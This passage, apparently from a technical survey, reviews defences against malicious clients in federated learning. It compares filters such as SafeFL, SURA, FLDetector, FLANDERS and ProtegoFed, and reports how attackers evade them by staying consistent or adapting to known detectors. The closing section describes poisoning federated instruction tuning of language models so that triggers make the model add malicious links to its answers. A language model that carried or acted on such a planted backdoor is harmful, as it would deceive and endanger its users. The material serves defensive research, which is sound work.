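*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, which creates a labelled test set from the history of the global model. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages the largest cluster and saves each new global model. It then repeatedly adjusts the inputs and labels of 100 artificial examples, aiming for 15 steps of training on them to turn one saved model into the model saved 15 rounds later. The examples need not resemble the clients' data, as long as malicious and honest models perform differently on them.

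From then on, the server scores each client's model by its loss on these examples. One version of SafeFL accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median. The other, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and accepts the clients in the largest cluster, so it doesn't have to reject half of the clients in every round.

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL-CL on five image data sets, with 30% of the clients malicious. It classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly across an untargeted attack, two backdoor attacks and a mixture of untargeted and backdoor attacks. FLTrust, which they treated as a filter, classified 71% to 89% correctly. With no attack, FLTrust wrongly flagged 11% to 25% of clients, while SafeFL-CL flagged at most 2%.

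There is some doubt about how Dou and colleagues calculated these detection rates. The median version flags half of all clients, so when 30% are malicious, it must wrongly flag at least 20% of all clients, and its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Yet the study reports 89% to 100% for it under the same attacks. SafeFL-CL's results do not have this problem.

SafeFL also depends on an early clustering step, which is the kind of filter it is meant to improve on. If that step admits poisoned models, they influence the saved global models and therefore the examples that the server uses for the rest of training.

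### Unlearning ten images

Kim and colleagues' method, SURA, needs only ten correctly labelled images. The server trains a copy of the client's model to do worse on these images, which researchers call unlearning, and measures how far the loss rises. The test relies on backdoored models responding differently to unlearning than honest ones do, even when both classify the images equally well at the start.

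For each client, the server

1. adds 90% of the client's update and 10% of the round's average update to the global model;
2. measures the loss on the ten images;
3. takes 12 training steps that increase the loss, using the same images each time;
4. measures the loss again and records the rise;
5. subtracts the clients' median rise and divides by a robust measure of spread, and rejects the client if the result is above 2.03.

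The method applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using running averages of their means and variances. The 12 steps change these averages as well as the parameters, and these changes can obscure the difference between clients. SURA therefore restores the global model's running averages before the second measurement. At the same false positive rate, this reduced the average attack success rate from 29% to 0.8%.

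The main experiment used CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Six backdoor attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.4%. SURA rejected 95% of the malicious updates and 1.7% of the honest ones. With the same ten images, MASA, an earlier unlearning test, let the backdoors work on 80% of the chosen inputs, and it needed 500 images to reach similar protection. Ten images cover at most a tenth of the classes in CIFAR-100, so SURA evidently does not need a representative sample. Three other random sets of ten images gave similar results.

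The result carried over only partly to another task. When Kim and colleagues applied the same settings to CIFAR-10 with a different network, the average success rate rose to 26%. They had calibrated the cutoff on earlier CIFAR-100 runs and did not adjust it. An operator would therefore need trial runs with known honest clients before relying on the filter for a new model.

The images must also stay secret. Attackers who knew how SURA worked but did not have its images succeeded on less than 1% of the chosen inputs. When Kim and colleagues gave them the exact ten images and let them adjust both the direction and the length of their updates, they succeeded on 95%.

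### Why a backdoor can pass every test

The server does not know the attacker's trigger and cannot try it on the model, so the tests above look for side effects of planting the backdoor. Random inputs are unlikely to activate the backdoor itself. If one random input in a million did so, DeepSight's three sets of 20,000 would have only about a 6% chance of including such an input.

A small test set can also leave much of a model untested. Suppose a fully connected layer receives 512 values and the server has 100 test images. The layer's inputs for these images span at most 100 of the 512 dimensions. A change to the layer's weights that affects only the other dimensions leaves the model's answers to all 100 images unchanged, so neither loss nor error on those images can reveal it.

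*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar construction to link backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. If a model has adversarial examples, then under certain conditions an attacker can change one layer so that the model gives those wrong answers to the unaltered inputs, while its answers to a given set of ordinary inputs stay the same.

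An edge-case backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer on rare inputs that would otherwise be easy to classify and that a server is especially unlikely to test. In one example, the attacker labels a particular airline's planes as trucks. An edge-case set contains labelled examples whose inputs each have a probability above zero but at most $p$ in the clients' data, where $p$ is a small positive number. The probability must be above zero because a server can more easily recognise inputs that never occur in the clients' data as foreign. Honest clients can weaken the backdoor if they hold correctly labelled examples of the same kind, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of the edge-case examples.

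Wang and colleagues then give two propositions about how hard it is to detect backdoors in networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

The first proposition assumes the server has a network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answer to every input. Deciding whether the two agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The proof turns the formula into a network that differs from $g$ somewhere exactly when such a choice exists. A fast way to find every hidden difference would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

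According to the second proposition, a backdoor can occupy such a small share of the possible inputs that methods based on gradients are very unlikely to find it. Gradients show how the output changes as the input changes, so a server might follow them in search of suspicious inputs. Suppose that an input consists of 100 independent random numbers between 0 and 1. One function always returns zero, and the other returns zero unless the average of the numbers exceeds 0.9. By a standard inequality, the chance of this is below $e^{-32}$, or about one in $10^{14}$. Everywhere else, both functions and their gradients are zero, so a search that starts from a typical input has nothing to follow. (The published proof sketch sets the threshold at 0.5, which half of all inputs exceed, but the idea works with a higher one.)

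The first proposition rules out a fast test that is right about every possible network, unless every problem in NP also has a fast solution. It does not show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are hard to find, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and the networks in the proof are built to encode logical formulas, not trained on photographs or text. The proposition also concerns a stricter test than a filter needs. Every real classifier makes some mistakes, so a test for perfect agreement with $g$ would reject honest models too. A filter only has to separate malicious clients from honest ones, and it can use the previous global model and the other clients' updates, which the proposition leaves out.

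The second proposition has another limitation. Its example defeats random tests and gradient searches, but anyone who reads the function's formula can see that an input of all ones triggers it. Trained networks are much harder to read, though the server has their parameters.

The propositions assume that the server has $g$, but in practice it knows the correct answers only for the examples it has collected, if it has any. A failed test can be good evidence against a client, but a passed test does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

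## Scores from a client's past behaviour

A client with unusual data tends to send unusual updates in every round, so its past updates may predict its next one better than other clients' updates do. In the seven-client round, the honest client E sent (0.2, 1.0), far from the other honest clients. If E sends (0.2, 0.9) in the next round, that update will still be far from the median but only 0.1 from E's previous one. Combining a client's past updates also averages out the noise of single rounds, as FoolsGold's totals do.

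Scores based on past behaviour assume that an attacker behaves less predictably than an honest client. G, the careful attacker, could send (0.8, −0.3) in both rounds and look even steadier than E.

### Predicting the next update with FLDetector

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, reason that an honest client follows the same training procedure in every round, while an attacker makes up its updates. They describe the method for clients that send a single gradient, which is the update apart from its sign and scale. Let $g_i^t$ be the gradient from client $i$ in round $t$. When the global model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, an honest client's gradient changes too, by an amount that depends on the curvature of its loss (how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change). The server predicts the new gradient as the last one plus the estimated curvature $\hat H^t$ times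 the change in the global model:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The prediction would be exact if the server had the client's own average curvature between the two models. The server doesn't have this, and the full curvature matrix for 1.7 million parameters would have about 3 trillion entries. Instead, the server uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to estimate the product of the curvature and the difference between the models. It computes this from changes in the global model and the combined gradient over the last ten rounds, and uses the same estimate for every client.

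The outlier score is the prediction error as a share of all clients' errors, averaged over the last $N=10$ rounds:

$$s_i^t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{\lVert \hat g_i^{\,t-r}-g_i^{\,t-r}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert \hat g_j^{\,t-r}-g_j^{\,t-r}\rVert}.$$

From the 50th round, the server checks whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training.

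To see what affects the score, suppose the global model has one parameter, which moves from 0 to 1, and the shared curvature estimate is 2. The server then expects every client's gradient to rise by 2.

| Client | Last gradient | Prediction | New gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −10 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Honest, unusual data | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Honest, curvature of 6 | −30 | −28 | −24 | 4 |
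| Malicious, reverses its gradient in both rounds | 10 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Malicious, starts reversing in the second round | −10 | −8 | 8 | 16 |
| Malicious, trains normally on poisoned data | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The client that changes its behaviour has the largest error. A client that reverses its gradient in both rounds has the same error as an honest client whose curvature differs from the shared estimate. The last attacker has no error, because it follows the training procedure and only its data are bad.

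Zhang, Cao and colleagues present a theorem that honest clients have lower expected scores than attackers who reverse their gradients in every round. The theorem assumes IID data, plain averaging, a smooth loss and a small learning rate. But the published proof calculates the attacker's error as if the attacker had sent its true gradient in the previous round, so it covers only the round in which the reversal begins, when the error is easiest to see.

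### What FLDetector catches

In the original experiments, 28% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. On FEMNIST, with 300 writers as clients, FLDetector found all 84 attackers under each of four attacks, one untargeted and three backdoors. It wrongly flagged up to 20% of honest clients when the server used plain averaging, but at most 3% with Krum, a trimmed mean or a coordinate-wise median. Zhang, Cao and colleagues suggest that these robust aggregation rules improve the curvature estimate, which the attackers can otherwise distort.

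The curvature term was essential on FEMNIST. With the median and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, FLDetector classified every client correctly, but a version without the term, which used the last gradient as the prediction, classified only 26% correctly. The term mattered much less on CIFAR-10. With the median, the full method classified 87% to 100% of clients correctly across the four attacks, and the simpler version classified 81% to 100% correctly.

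FLDetector also needs a robust average to deal with the attackers it misses. On handwritten digits with plain averaging, it missed three of 28 attackers who enlarged their backdoored updates, and the backdoor still worked on 99.6% of the chosen inputs. On CIFAR-10 with the median, FLDetector cut the three backdoors' success rates on the chosen inputs from 91–95% to about 2%.

In another test, the attackers were active for only 50 of every 100 rounds. Their scores rose quickly when the attack began, and FLDetector could identify them after about ten rounds. When the attack paused, their scores fell back to the level of the honest clients, so a server that had not already removed them would soon be unable to tell them apart by score.

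Khan and colleagues retested FLDetector with 20% malicious clients, making the tasks slightly harder by perturbing the images or the labels. FLDetector made no errors on handwritten digits or clothing images. On FEMNIST, it missed every attacker under both kinds of perturbation, which they attribute to the natural differences between writers. These differences affect FLDetector even though it compares clients with their own past, because it uses one curvature estimate for all clients and the server still has to separate the clients' prediction errors into groups.

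The original study also used FEMNIST and missed no attackers, so differences between writers cannot be the whole explanation. Its learning rate was 0.001, while Khan and colleagues used a local learning rate of 0.05. The lower rate may have made honest gradients easier to predict because the global model changed little between rounds.

They also tested an attacker who knows how FLDetector works. The table gives the error rates when 20% of the clients were malicious.

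| Data | Honest clients flagged, single gradients | Attackers missed, single gradients | Honest clients flagged, federated averaging | Attackers missed, federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Clothing images | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the worst case, on handwritten digits with single gradients, the filter removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers, so attackers rose from 20% of all clients to 31% of the remaining clients.

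Zhang, Cao and colleagues had also tested an informed attacker, and their result was more reassuring. Detection became less accurate as the attacker stayed closer to the server's predictions, but the backdoor also became weaker and its success rate remained low. They tested only one backdoor, on CIFAR-10 with the median. Khan and colleagues measured their error rates under an untargeted attack, and those rates do not by themselves show how much accuracy the model lost.

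*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also finds FLDetector inaccurate in many cases and, like Khan and colleagues, attributes this to non-IID data. Dou and colleagues warn that detection methods of this kind often flag honest clients, especially when untargeted attacks and backdoors occur together.

### Forecasting all clients together with FLANDERS

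Some history-based filters are meant for federations with very many attackers. Gupta and colleagues (2022) report in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* that their filter, MUD-HoG, which uses both long and short histories of each client's gradients, works with up to 47.5% malicious clients. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2025) say in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* that their filter, FLANDERS, works even when malicious clients far outnumber honest ones. Flower, a software framework for federated learning, now includes FLANDERS, according to the FLANDERS project page.

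FLANDERS treats the submitted models as a time series. In each round, the server arranges them in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one column per client and one row per parameter. It then forecasts the next matrix with a matrix autoregressive model, which predicts a matrix from earlier ones. The simplest model of this kind has the form

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B,$$

where $A$ describes how parameters influence one another and $B$ how clients do. The server fits both to past rounds. A client's outlier score is the gap between its column in the forecast and the model it actually sends.

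This score compares a client's model with a forecast based on its past behaviour, rather than with the centre of the current round, so it does not directly require an honest majority. Suppose eight of ten clients behave honestly for 20 rounds and then attack. Their models depart from their forecasts and the other two clients' models do not, so the eight attackers get the highest scores.

FLANDERS learns its forecast only from the clients' own submissions. If the same eight clients attack from the first round, the server fits $A$ and $B$ mostly to malicious models. The attackers can then follow the forecast closely by continuing as they began, and the two honest clients may have the larger errors, because the error only measures how far a client departs from the earlier pattern. The reconstruction-error filter by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by learning from public data.

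The claim that FLANDERS can withstand a malicious majority therefore depends on a period of mostly honest training, or some other source of trustworthy history. From the start of the attack, the server must also identify the attackers' models correctly and keep them out of that history, or the forecast will adapt to them. Even one accepted attack can make the next round harder to judge, because every client then starts from the altered global model and honest models may also depart from the forecast.

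Forecasting whole models is also impractical. The matrix $A$ would be as large as the full curvature matrix that FLDetector avoids computing, so a server has to simplify $A$ or forecast only some of the parameters. If it forecasts only some parameters, an attacker's changes to the rest do not affect the score.

### Reported losses in FL-LTD

A much simpler history consists of one number per client per round. Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, ask each client to report its average training loss $\ell_i^t$ along with its update. Their method, FL-LTD, computes the relative change since the previous round,

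$$\frac{\lvert \ell_i^t-\ell_i^{t-1}\rvert}{\ell_i^{t-1}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, is a change of about 25%. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss barely changes while still high, which may indicate that the client is not really training.

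The server keeps flagged clients but reduces their weight for a fixed number of rounds. Each round without a new anomaly brings a client closer to recovering its full weight. This delay stops an attacker from regaining its influence after one normal round, and its fixed length limits how long a false alarm reduces an honest client's weight.

In a test on non-IID handwritten digits, FL-LTD reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The test ran for 20 rounds with only five clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client falsified its reported loss, but plain averaging does not use that number, so a false report alone could not have reduced accuracy to 41%. Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain what else reduced it.

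FL-LTD also detects attackers only if they report suspicious losses. A malicious client can send a harmful update while reporting a loss that falls at an ordinary rate. The server cannot check the reported loss without the client's data, and FL-LTD does not examine the update itself.

### Learned trust scores

A reputation system combines several kinds of evidence into a running trust score for each client. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, uses three: the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model, how far the model's length is from the median, and how the client's contribution affects accuracy on a small test set held by the server. The trust score $T_i^t$, which starts at 1, changes by the rule

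$$T_i^{t+1}=T_i^t\,(1-\lambda A_i+\eta C_i),$$

where $A_i$ measures how abnormal the client looks and $C_i$ the quality of its contribution. The default settings are $\lambda=0.3$ and $\eta=0.2$.

If $A_i$ and $C_i$ range from 0 to 1, a client that looks fully abnormal and contributes nothing for five consecutive rounds falls to a trust score of 0.17. A single such round reduces its score from 1 to 0.7, and two perfect rounds bring it back to 1. An occasional attack therefore has little lasting effect on the score under these settings.

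Palit adds a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. In each round, the network chooses whether to raise, lower or maintain each client's trust. The reward increases with accuracy and when the network penalises malicious clients, and decreases when attacks succeed or the network penalises honest clients. Training on this reward requires knowing which clients are malicious, so the network has to learn in simulated attacks before an operator can use it.

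Palit tested the system on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, 20% of them malicious. Five clients took part in each round, and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 61.5% and a backdoor worked on 41% of the chosen inputs. The ROC-AUC for detection was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious client is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

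In a separate series of runs, detection got worse as the system gathered more history. The average ROC-AUC fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.50 in the last, while the attack success rate rose from 1% to 43%. Palit credits the system's performance to evidence that accumulates over rounds, but there is little sign in these figures that the system learned to recognise attackers.

The results were worse when clients' data differed more. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 67% to 46% and raised the attack success rate from 44% to 61%. Removing the server's test set reduced ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

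Palit compared the deep Q-network only with other ways of choosing the trust adjustments, including random choice. The alternatives all ended at about 16% accuracy, which means that poorly chosen adjustments can stop the model from learning. Without results for plain averaging or a fixed filter, it is unclear whether the learned adjustments protected the model at all.

### Clients without a useful history

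A history-based score works only if clients take part more than once. In the language task in Khan and colleagues' large-scale tests, the server drew 50 of 342,477 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. If the draws are random, only about 2% of clients take part more than once. FLDetector needs an update from the previous round to make any prediction, and Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device federations. It is better suited to cross-silo federations.

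The server also has to recognise returning clients. Palit cites research on malicious clients that disconnect and rejoin with new strategies. If newcomers start with full trust, as in Palit's rule, an attacker can escape a bad record by creating another account. Starting newcomers with low trust would make this less useful but would also penalise honest ones, who make up nearly all the clients in a large cross-device federation.

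The storage a server needs depends on how much of the history it keeps. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to save every client's update from every round of a small digit-recognition task for FedRecover, a method that uses old updates to repair a poisoned model. They warn that other history-based defences face the same problem. FLDetector needs far less because it uses only each client's last gradient and ten rounds of changes in the global model and the combined gradient. For 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters stored as four-byte numbers, this comes to about 0.8 GB. With 300,000 clients, the last gradients alone would take about 2 TB.

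Attackers can also behave well until they have a good record. If the server averages a client's score over 100 rounds, ten malicious rounds after 90 honest ones make up only a tenth of the average. FLDetector's ten-round window would contain only the attack, but the attack would stop affecting the score ten rounds after it ends. A malicious client can also be consistent from the beginning. Palit describes PoisonedFL, an attack that evades existing defences by keeping malicious updates consistent from round to round.

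A score may identify the attacker too late. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single malicious update can install a working backdoor, and removing the client afterwards protects only future rounds. FLDetector deals with this by restarting training, which discards the poisoned model along with all the honest clients' work since the first round.

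## Turning scores into exclusions

An outlier score ranks the clients, but the server still needs a rule for which ones to exclude. In the seven-client round, each update can be scored by its distance from the coordinate-wise median, (0.9, 0.0). The honest clients A, B, C and D are between 0.10 and 0.22 away, G, the careful attacker, is 0.32 away, and E, the honest client with unusual data, is 1.22 away. F, the crude attacker, is 6.90 away, more than five times as far as any other client. Even so, the common rule of excluding any value more than three standard deviations above the mean does not exclude F.

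### Standard deviations and medians

The rule flags any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. The seven distances have a mean of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 2.32, so F is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. F escapes the flag because it inflates the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. Moving F further out makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows with it. Among $n$ values, none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ population standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.45 for seven values and exactly 3 for ten, so the rule cannot flag any client in a round of ten or fewer.

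Larger rounds do not solve the problem if several attackers send similar updates. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients have the same high score, that score is at most $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations above the mean, however many clients take part. The limit is 3 for a share of 10% and 2 for a share of 20%. The three-standard-deviation rule therefore misses attackers with identical scores if they make up at least a tenth of the round.

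A minority of attackers has much less influence on a rule based on medians. The server finds the median score, here 0.22, and the median distance of the scores from it, here 0.12. This second number is called the median absolute deviation. The server multiplies it by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. On this scale, F is 36 deviations above the median, E is 5.4 and G is 0.5. A cutoff of 3 catches F, but it also drops E and keeps G. A cutoff of 6 would catch only F.

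The median absolute deviation is zero if more than half of the scores are equal. This happens if only the five honest clients take part, because A, B and D are then all exactly 0.10 from the new median, (1.0, 0.1). SURA, the unlearning test by Kim and colleagues, then uses the standard deviation instead. This puts E 2.6 standard deviations above the median score, so a cutoff of 3 keeps E but SURA's cutoff of 2.03 excludes it. Exact ties are unlikely among distances between long updates, but more likely among scores that take few values, such as error rates on a hundred examples.

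The table compares six rules. The error is the distance between the resulting average and the honest mean, (0.84, 0.24).

| Rule | Removed from the seven-client round | Error | Removed if only the five honest clients take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the two highest scores | E and F | 0.29 | C and E |
| Remove scores over 3 standard deviations above the mean | nobody | 0.99 | nobody |
| Remove scores over 3 scaled median deviations above the median | E and F | 0.29 | nobody |
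| Remove scores above the mean | F | 0.09 | E |
| Split the scores into two clusters and remove the smaller | F | 0.09 | E |
| Reduce the weight of scores over 3 scaled median deviations above the median | nobody | 0.17 | nobody |

Removing scores above the mean and removing the smaller cluster give the best results in the seven-client round, but only because F's score is so extreme that E's falls below the mean and into the larger cluster. If the server applied either rule again to the remaining six scores, it would remove E.

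In the last row, a client's weight is three divided by its number of deviations, so E keeps 55% of its weight and F keeps 8%. An attacker gains almost nothing by moving further out, because its weight falls as its distance grows. But F keeps some influence, so a backdoor may survive.

### Rounds in which nobody attacks

A rule that removes a fixed number of clients discards honest updates whenever nobody attacks. The median-loss version of SafeFL, for example, rejects about half of the clients in every round. Forcing a split into two clusters causes the same problem, because it separates even nearly identical clients.

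Nguyen and colleagues make this criticism of Auror, an early filter from *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), but the original method is more careful than the criticism suggests. For each parameter, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides values into a chosen number of groups around their averages. It then considers only the parameters whose two group averages are further apart than a set threshold, and removes a client only if that client was in the smaller group for more than half of those parameters.

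Shen and colleagues tested Auror with 30 clients on handwritten digits and traffic signs, with 10% to 30% of the clients malicious. Auror found every attacker, and accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. In one test, two honest clients were in the smaller group for three of the 64 parameters that passed the threshold, far short of the half needed for removal. Auror barely changed accuracy when there was no attack.

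These safeguards depend on the threshold, which was 0.02 for digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs. A server has to know how far apart honest clients' values normally are to choose it. The threshold also determines how much poisoning goes unnoticed. When 20% of the clients were malicious in the digit task, Auror found all of them if 18% of their examples were poisoned and none if 14% were. The undetected attack still worked on 34% of the targeted inputs. A backdoor that works a third of the time would be serious for many uses, although Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers who evade Auror cannot achieve their goal.

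Other filters check for separate groups before they split the clients. FLDetector does this with its prediction errors. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) converts each client's weights into a string of symbols, which removes small fluctuations, and compares the strings by cosine similarity. It then uses spectral clustering, which can infer the number of groups from the similarities. If there is only one group, the server accepts every client. Otherwise it splits the clients into two clusters and flags the smaller one. This assumes that honest clients form a single group, but hospitals with two types of scanner, for example, might form two without any attack.

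Dou and colleagues measured how several filters behave when all clients are honest, using five image data sets.

| Filter | Rule | Honest clients flagged with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | Split into two if there seems to be more than one group | 32–48% |
| FLAME | Keep one majority cluster | 35–44% |
| FreqFed | Keep the largest cluster | 11–19% |
| DeepSight | Reject clusters in which at least a third of clients look suspicious | 0–8% |

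FLDetector flagged many honest clients despite its check. DeepSight did best of the four, probably because it requires specific evidence against a cluster and does not reject clients merely for being outside the main group. The exact figures are uncertain because the rates the same study reports for SafeFL's median-loss version are inconsistent with that version's rule.

### Calibrating a cutoff

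A server can choose a cutoff from training runs in which it knows every client is honest. Kim and colleagues collected SURA's scores from such runs and set the cutoff at 2.03, the value that 2% of the scores exceeded. If the scores had followed a bell curve, the cutoff would have been 2.05. With 16 honest clients, a 2% error rate per client and independent errors, the server would wrongly reject at least one client in 28% of rounds.

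The cutoff still worked without recalibration when Kim and colleagues changed SURA's ten test images. Across four random sets of ten, SURA rejected 1.4% to 2.1% of honest updates and caught 92% to 96% of malicious ones.

SURA protected the model far less in the CIFAR-10 test with a different network, and the old cutoff may not be the only reason. MASA, the earlier unlearning test, also did worse there. With 500 images, the average attack success rate against it rose from 0.35% to 49%, so the new setting may be harder for unlearning tests in general.

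Honest updates usually become shorter during training, so a fixed limit on length or distance becomes too loose. A cutoff based on each round's median adapts to this, but it cannot distinguish an attack from a change in the honest population. For example, if a group of honest clients joins with new kinds of data, they may look like outliers until the model has learned from them.

The number of active attackers can also change between rounds. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that decide in each round whether to attack, so some rounds have no attackers and others have a malicious majority. The server has at least two clients known to be honest. In each round, it projects the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most and uses the distance between two known honest clients' updates to set how close together the members of a cluster must be.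 It then looks for a cluster of honest updates, using the known honest clients as a guide.

A small neural network generates artificial points near the boundary of this cluster to help keep honest clients at the edge from being excluded. The server clusters the real and artificial points together, so that the artificial ones can connect scattered honest updates to the main group. It leaves the artificial points out of the average.

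This method recalibrates in every round, but the result depends on which clients are known to be honest. If the distance comes from two hospitals with similar patients, a hospital with different patients may fall outside the cluster. The artificial points could also connect a malicious update near the boundary to the cluster.

### Excluding a client for one round or for good

A server can exclude a flagged client for the current round or ban it permanently. Dou and colleagues exclude clients only for the current round, because attackers may be active only in some rounds and because a permanent ban could remove honest clients.

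If a single rejection led to a ban, even a low error rate would exclude many honest clients. SURA wrongly rejected 1.65% of honest updates in its main test. At that rate, 81% of honest clients would be banned within 100 rounds if the errors were independent. In practice, errors can fall repeatedly on the same clients, as they did in the tests of FedMAST. Fewer honest clients would then be banned, but those the filter misjudges most often would almost certainly be among them.

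Excluding clients for only one round at a time lets attackers try again each round. In SURA's main test, about 19 malicious updates got through in 100 rounds. They did little lasting damage, since the backdoors rarely worked at the end of training. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that even a single malicious update can plant a lasting backdoor.

A compromise is to ban a client only after repeated flags, for example in 10 of the last 20 rounds. Independent errors at SURA's rate would then almost never lead to a ban. But a client like E, whose updates are unusual in every round, would be banned after 10 rounds. An attacker could avoid a ban by attacking less often.

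### Samples without an honest majority

Most of these rules need an honest majority among the clients in the current round. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, the probability that at least half of them are malicious is 3.3%. Over 100 rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is 96%. With 50 clients per round, the probability for a single round falls to about two in a million.

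Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients a server should draw. Let $\beta$ be the malicious share of the population, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the required probability that every round has an honest majority. A sufficient number is

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D}\right\rceil+2,\qquad D=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

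$D$ measures how far the malicious share is from one half, and it shrinks quickly as the share approaches one half. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the server needs 26 clients per round if 10% of the population is malicious, 57 if 20% is, and about 600 if 40% is. If the formula gives more clients than the federation has, the server can use every client in the federation. The number of rounds matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm.

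The formula is conservative. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training with a robust average failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, about half the number the formula requires.

Even when most clients in every round are honest, the server may have to prepare for many more attackers than it usually meets. In another experiment by Allouah and colleagues, 15 of 150 clients were malicious and the server drew 26 clients per round. To be 99% sure of never underestimating the number of attackers over 500 rounds, the server had to assume 11 per round, although the average was 2.6. A filter that removed 11 clients every time would discard at least eight honest ones in an average round.

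Drawing more clients reduces this waste, because the malicious share of each sample stays closer to the malicious share of the population, but the benefit eventually levels off. Allouah and colleagues found that with 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, drawing about 200 per round was enough to reduce the error caused by attackers to the lowest possible order of magnitude.

### Poison in every client's data

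An honest majority of clients does not help if nearly all clients have unknowingly collected poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* examines this problem in federated instruction tuning, where organisations jointly train a language model on questions and answers. The organisations may collect these examples from users or outside suppliers, some of whom can insert poisoned ones. Every organisation then trains honestly, but its update contains some of the backdoor, so no client stands out.

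In its experiments, a backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned and became pronounced at around 10%. The main tests used 25 clients with similar data, each with 10% poisoned examples. The attacker wanted the model to add a malicious link to its answers. When the trigger was a few odd words or a fixed sentence, the attack succeeded on 78% to nearly 100% of the chosen inputs without a defence, and on 94% to 99% with FreqFed, which filters whole clients. Krum and the coordinate-wise median did little better in most of these tests. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, both greatly reduced the attack's success on one of the four data sets, but neither did so on another.

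ProtegoFed therefore filters individual examples. To keep costs down, the organisations train only small matrices added to the language model, a method called LoRA. Before training begins, the clients and the server take three steps:

1. Each client computes the gradient that each of its examples produces in one of these matrices in the last layer, and transforms it into frequencies as FreqFed does. It clusters the examples and sends the server the average of the largest cluster.
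2. The server clusters these averages, takes the centre of the largest group and sends it to every client.
3. Each client adds this centre to its own examples, clusters them again and trains only on the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

The second and third steps help clients whose data are mostly poisoned, since their largest cluster would otherwise be mistaken for the clean one. Each client tries two clustering algorithms and rates the results by silhouette score, which measures how much closer each example is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. If neither score reaches a set minimum, the client doesn't split its data and treats all of it as clean. In tests with unequal amounts of poison across clients, removing these minimums barely changed the share of poisoned examples found, but it lowered the F1 score from 84% to 70% because clients discarded many more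 clean examples.

In the main tests, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was zero for all four attacks on all four data sets. In the hardest case, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. When none of the data were poisoned, it reduced the share of exactly correct answers by less than one percentage point. It also eliminated the backdoor in nine language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The three steps took about 13 seconds in total, and the clients perform them only once.

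The method still relies on clean data forming the largest group. In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% poisoned examples and the other 60% had 70%. One attacker poisoned half of the heavily poisoned clients, and a second attacker with a different trigger and target poisoned the other half. Clustering by each client alone found 11% of the poisoned examples, and adding the server's centre raised this to 99%. The clean group was still the largest because each attacker's group contained only 30% of the clients. A single attacker behind all the poison could have formed the largest group. ProtegoFed fails when poisoned examples dominate on every client.

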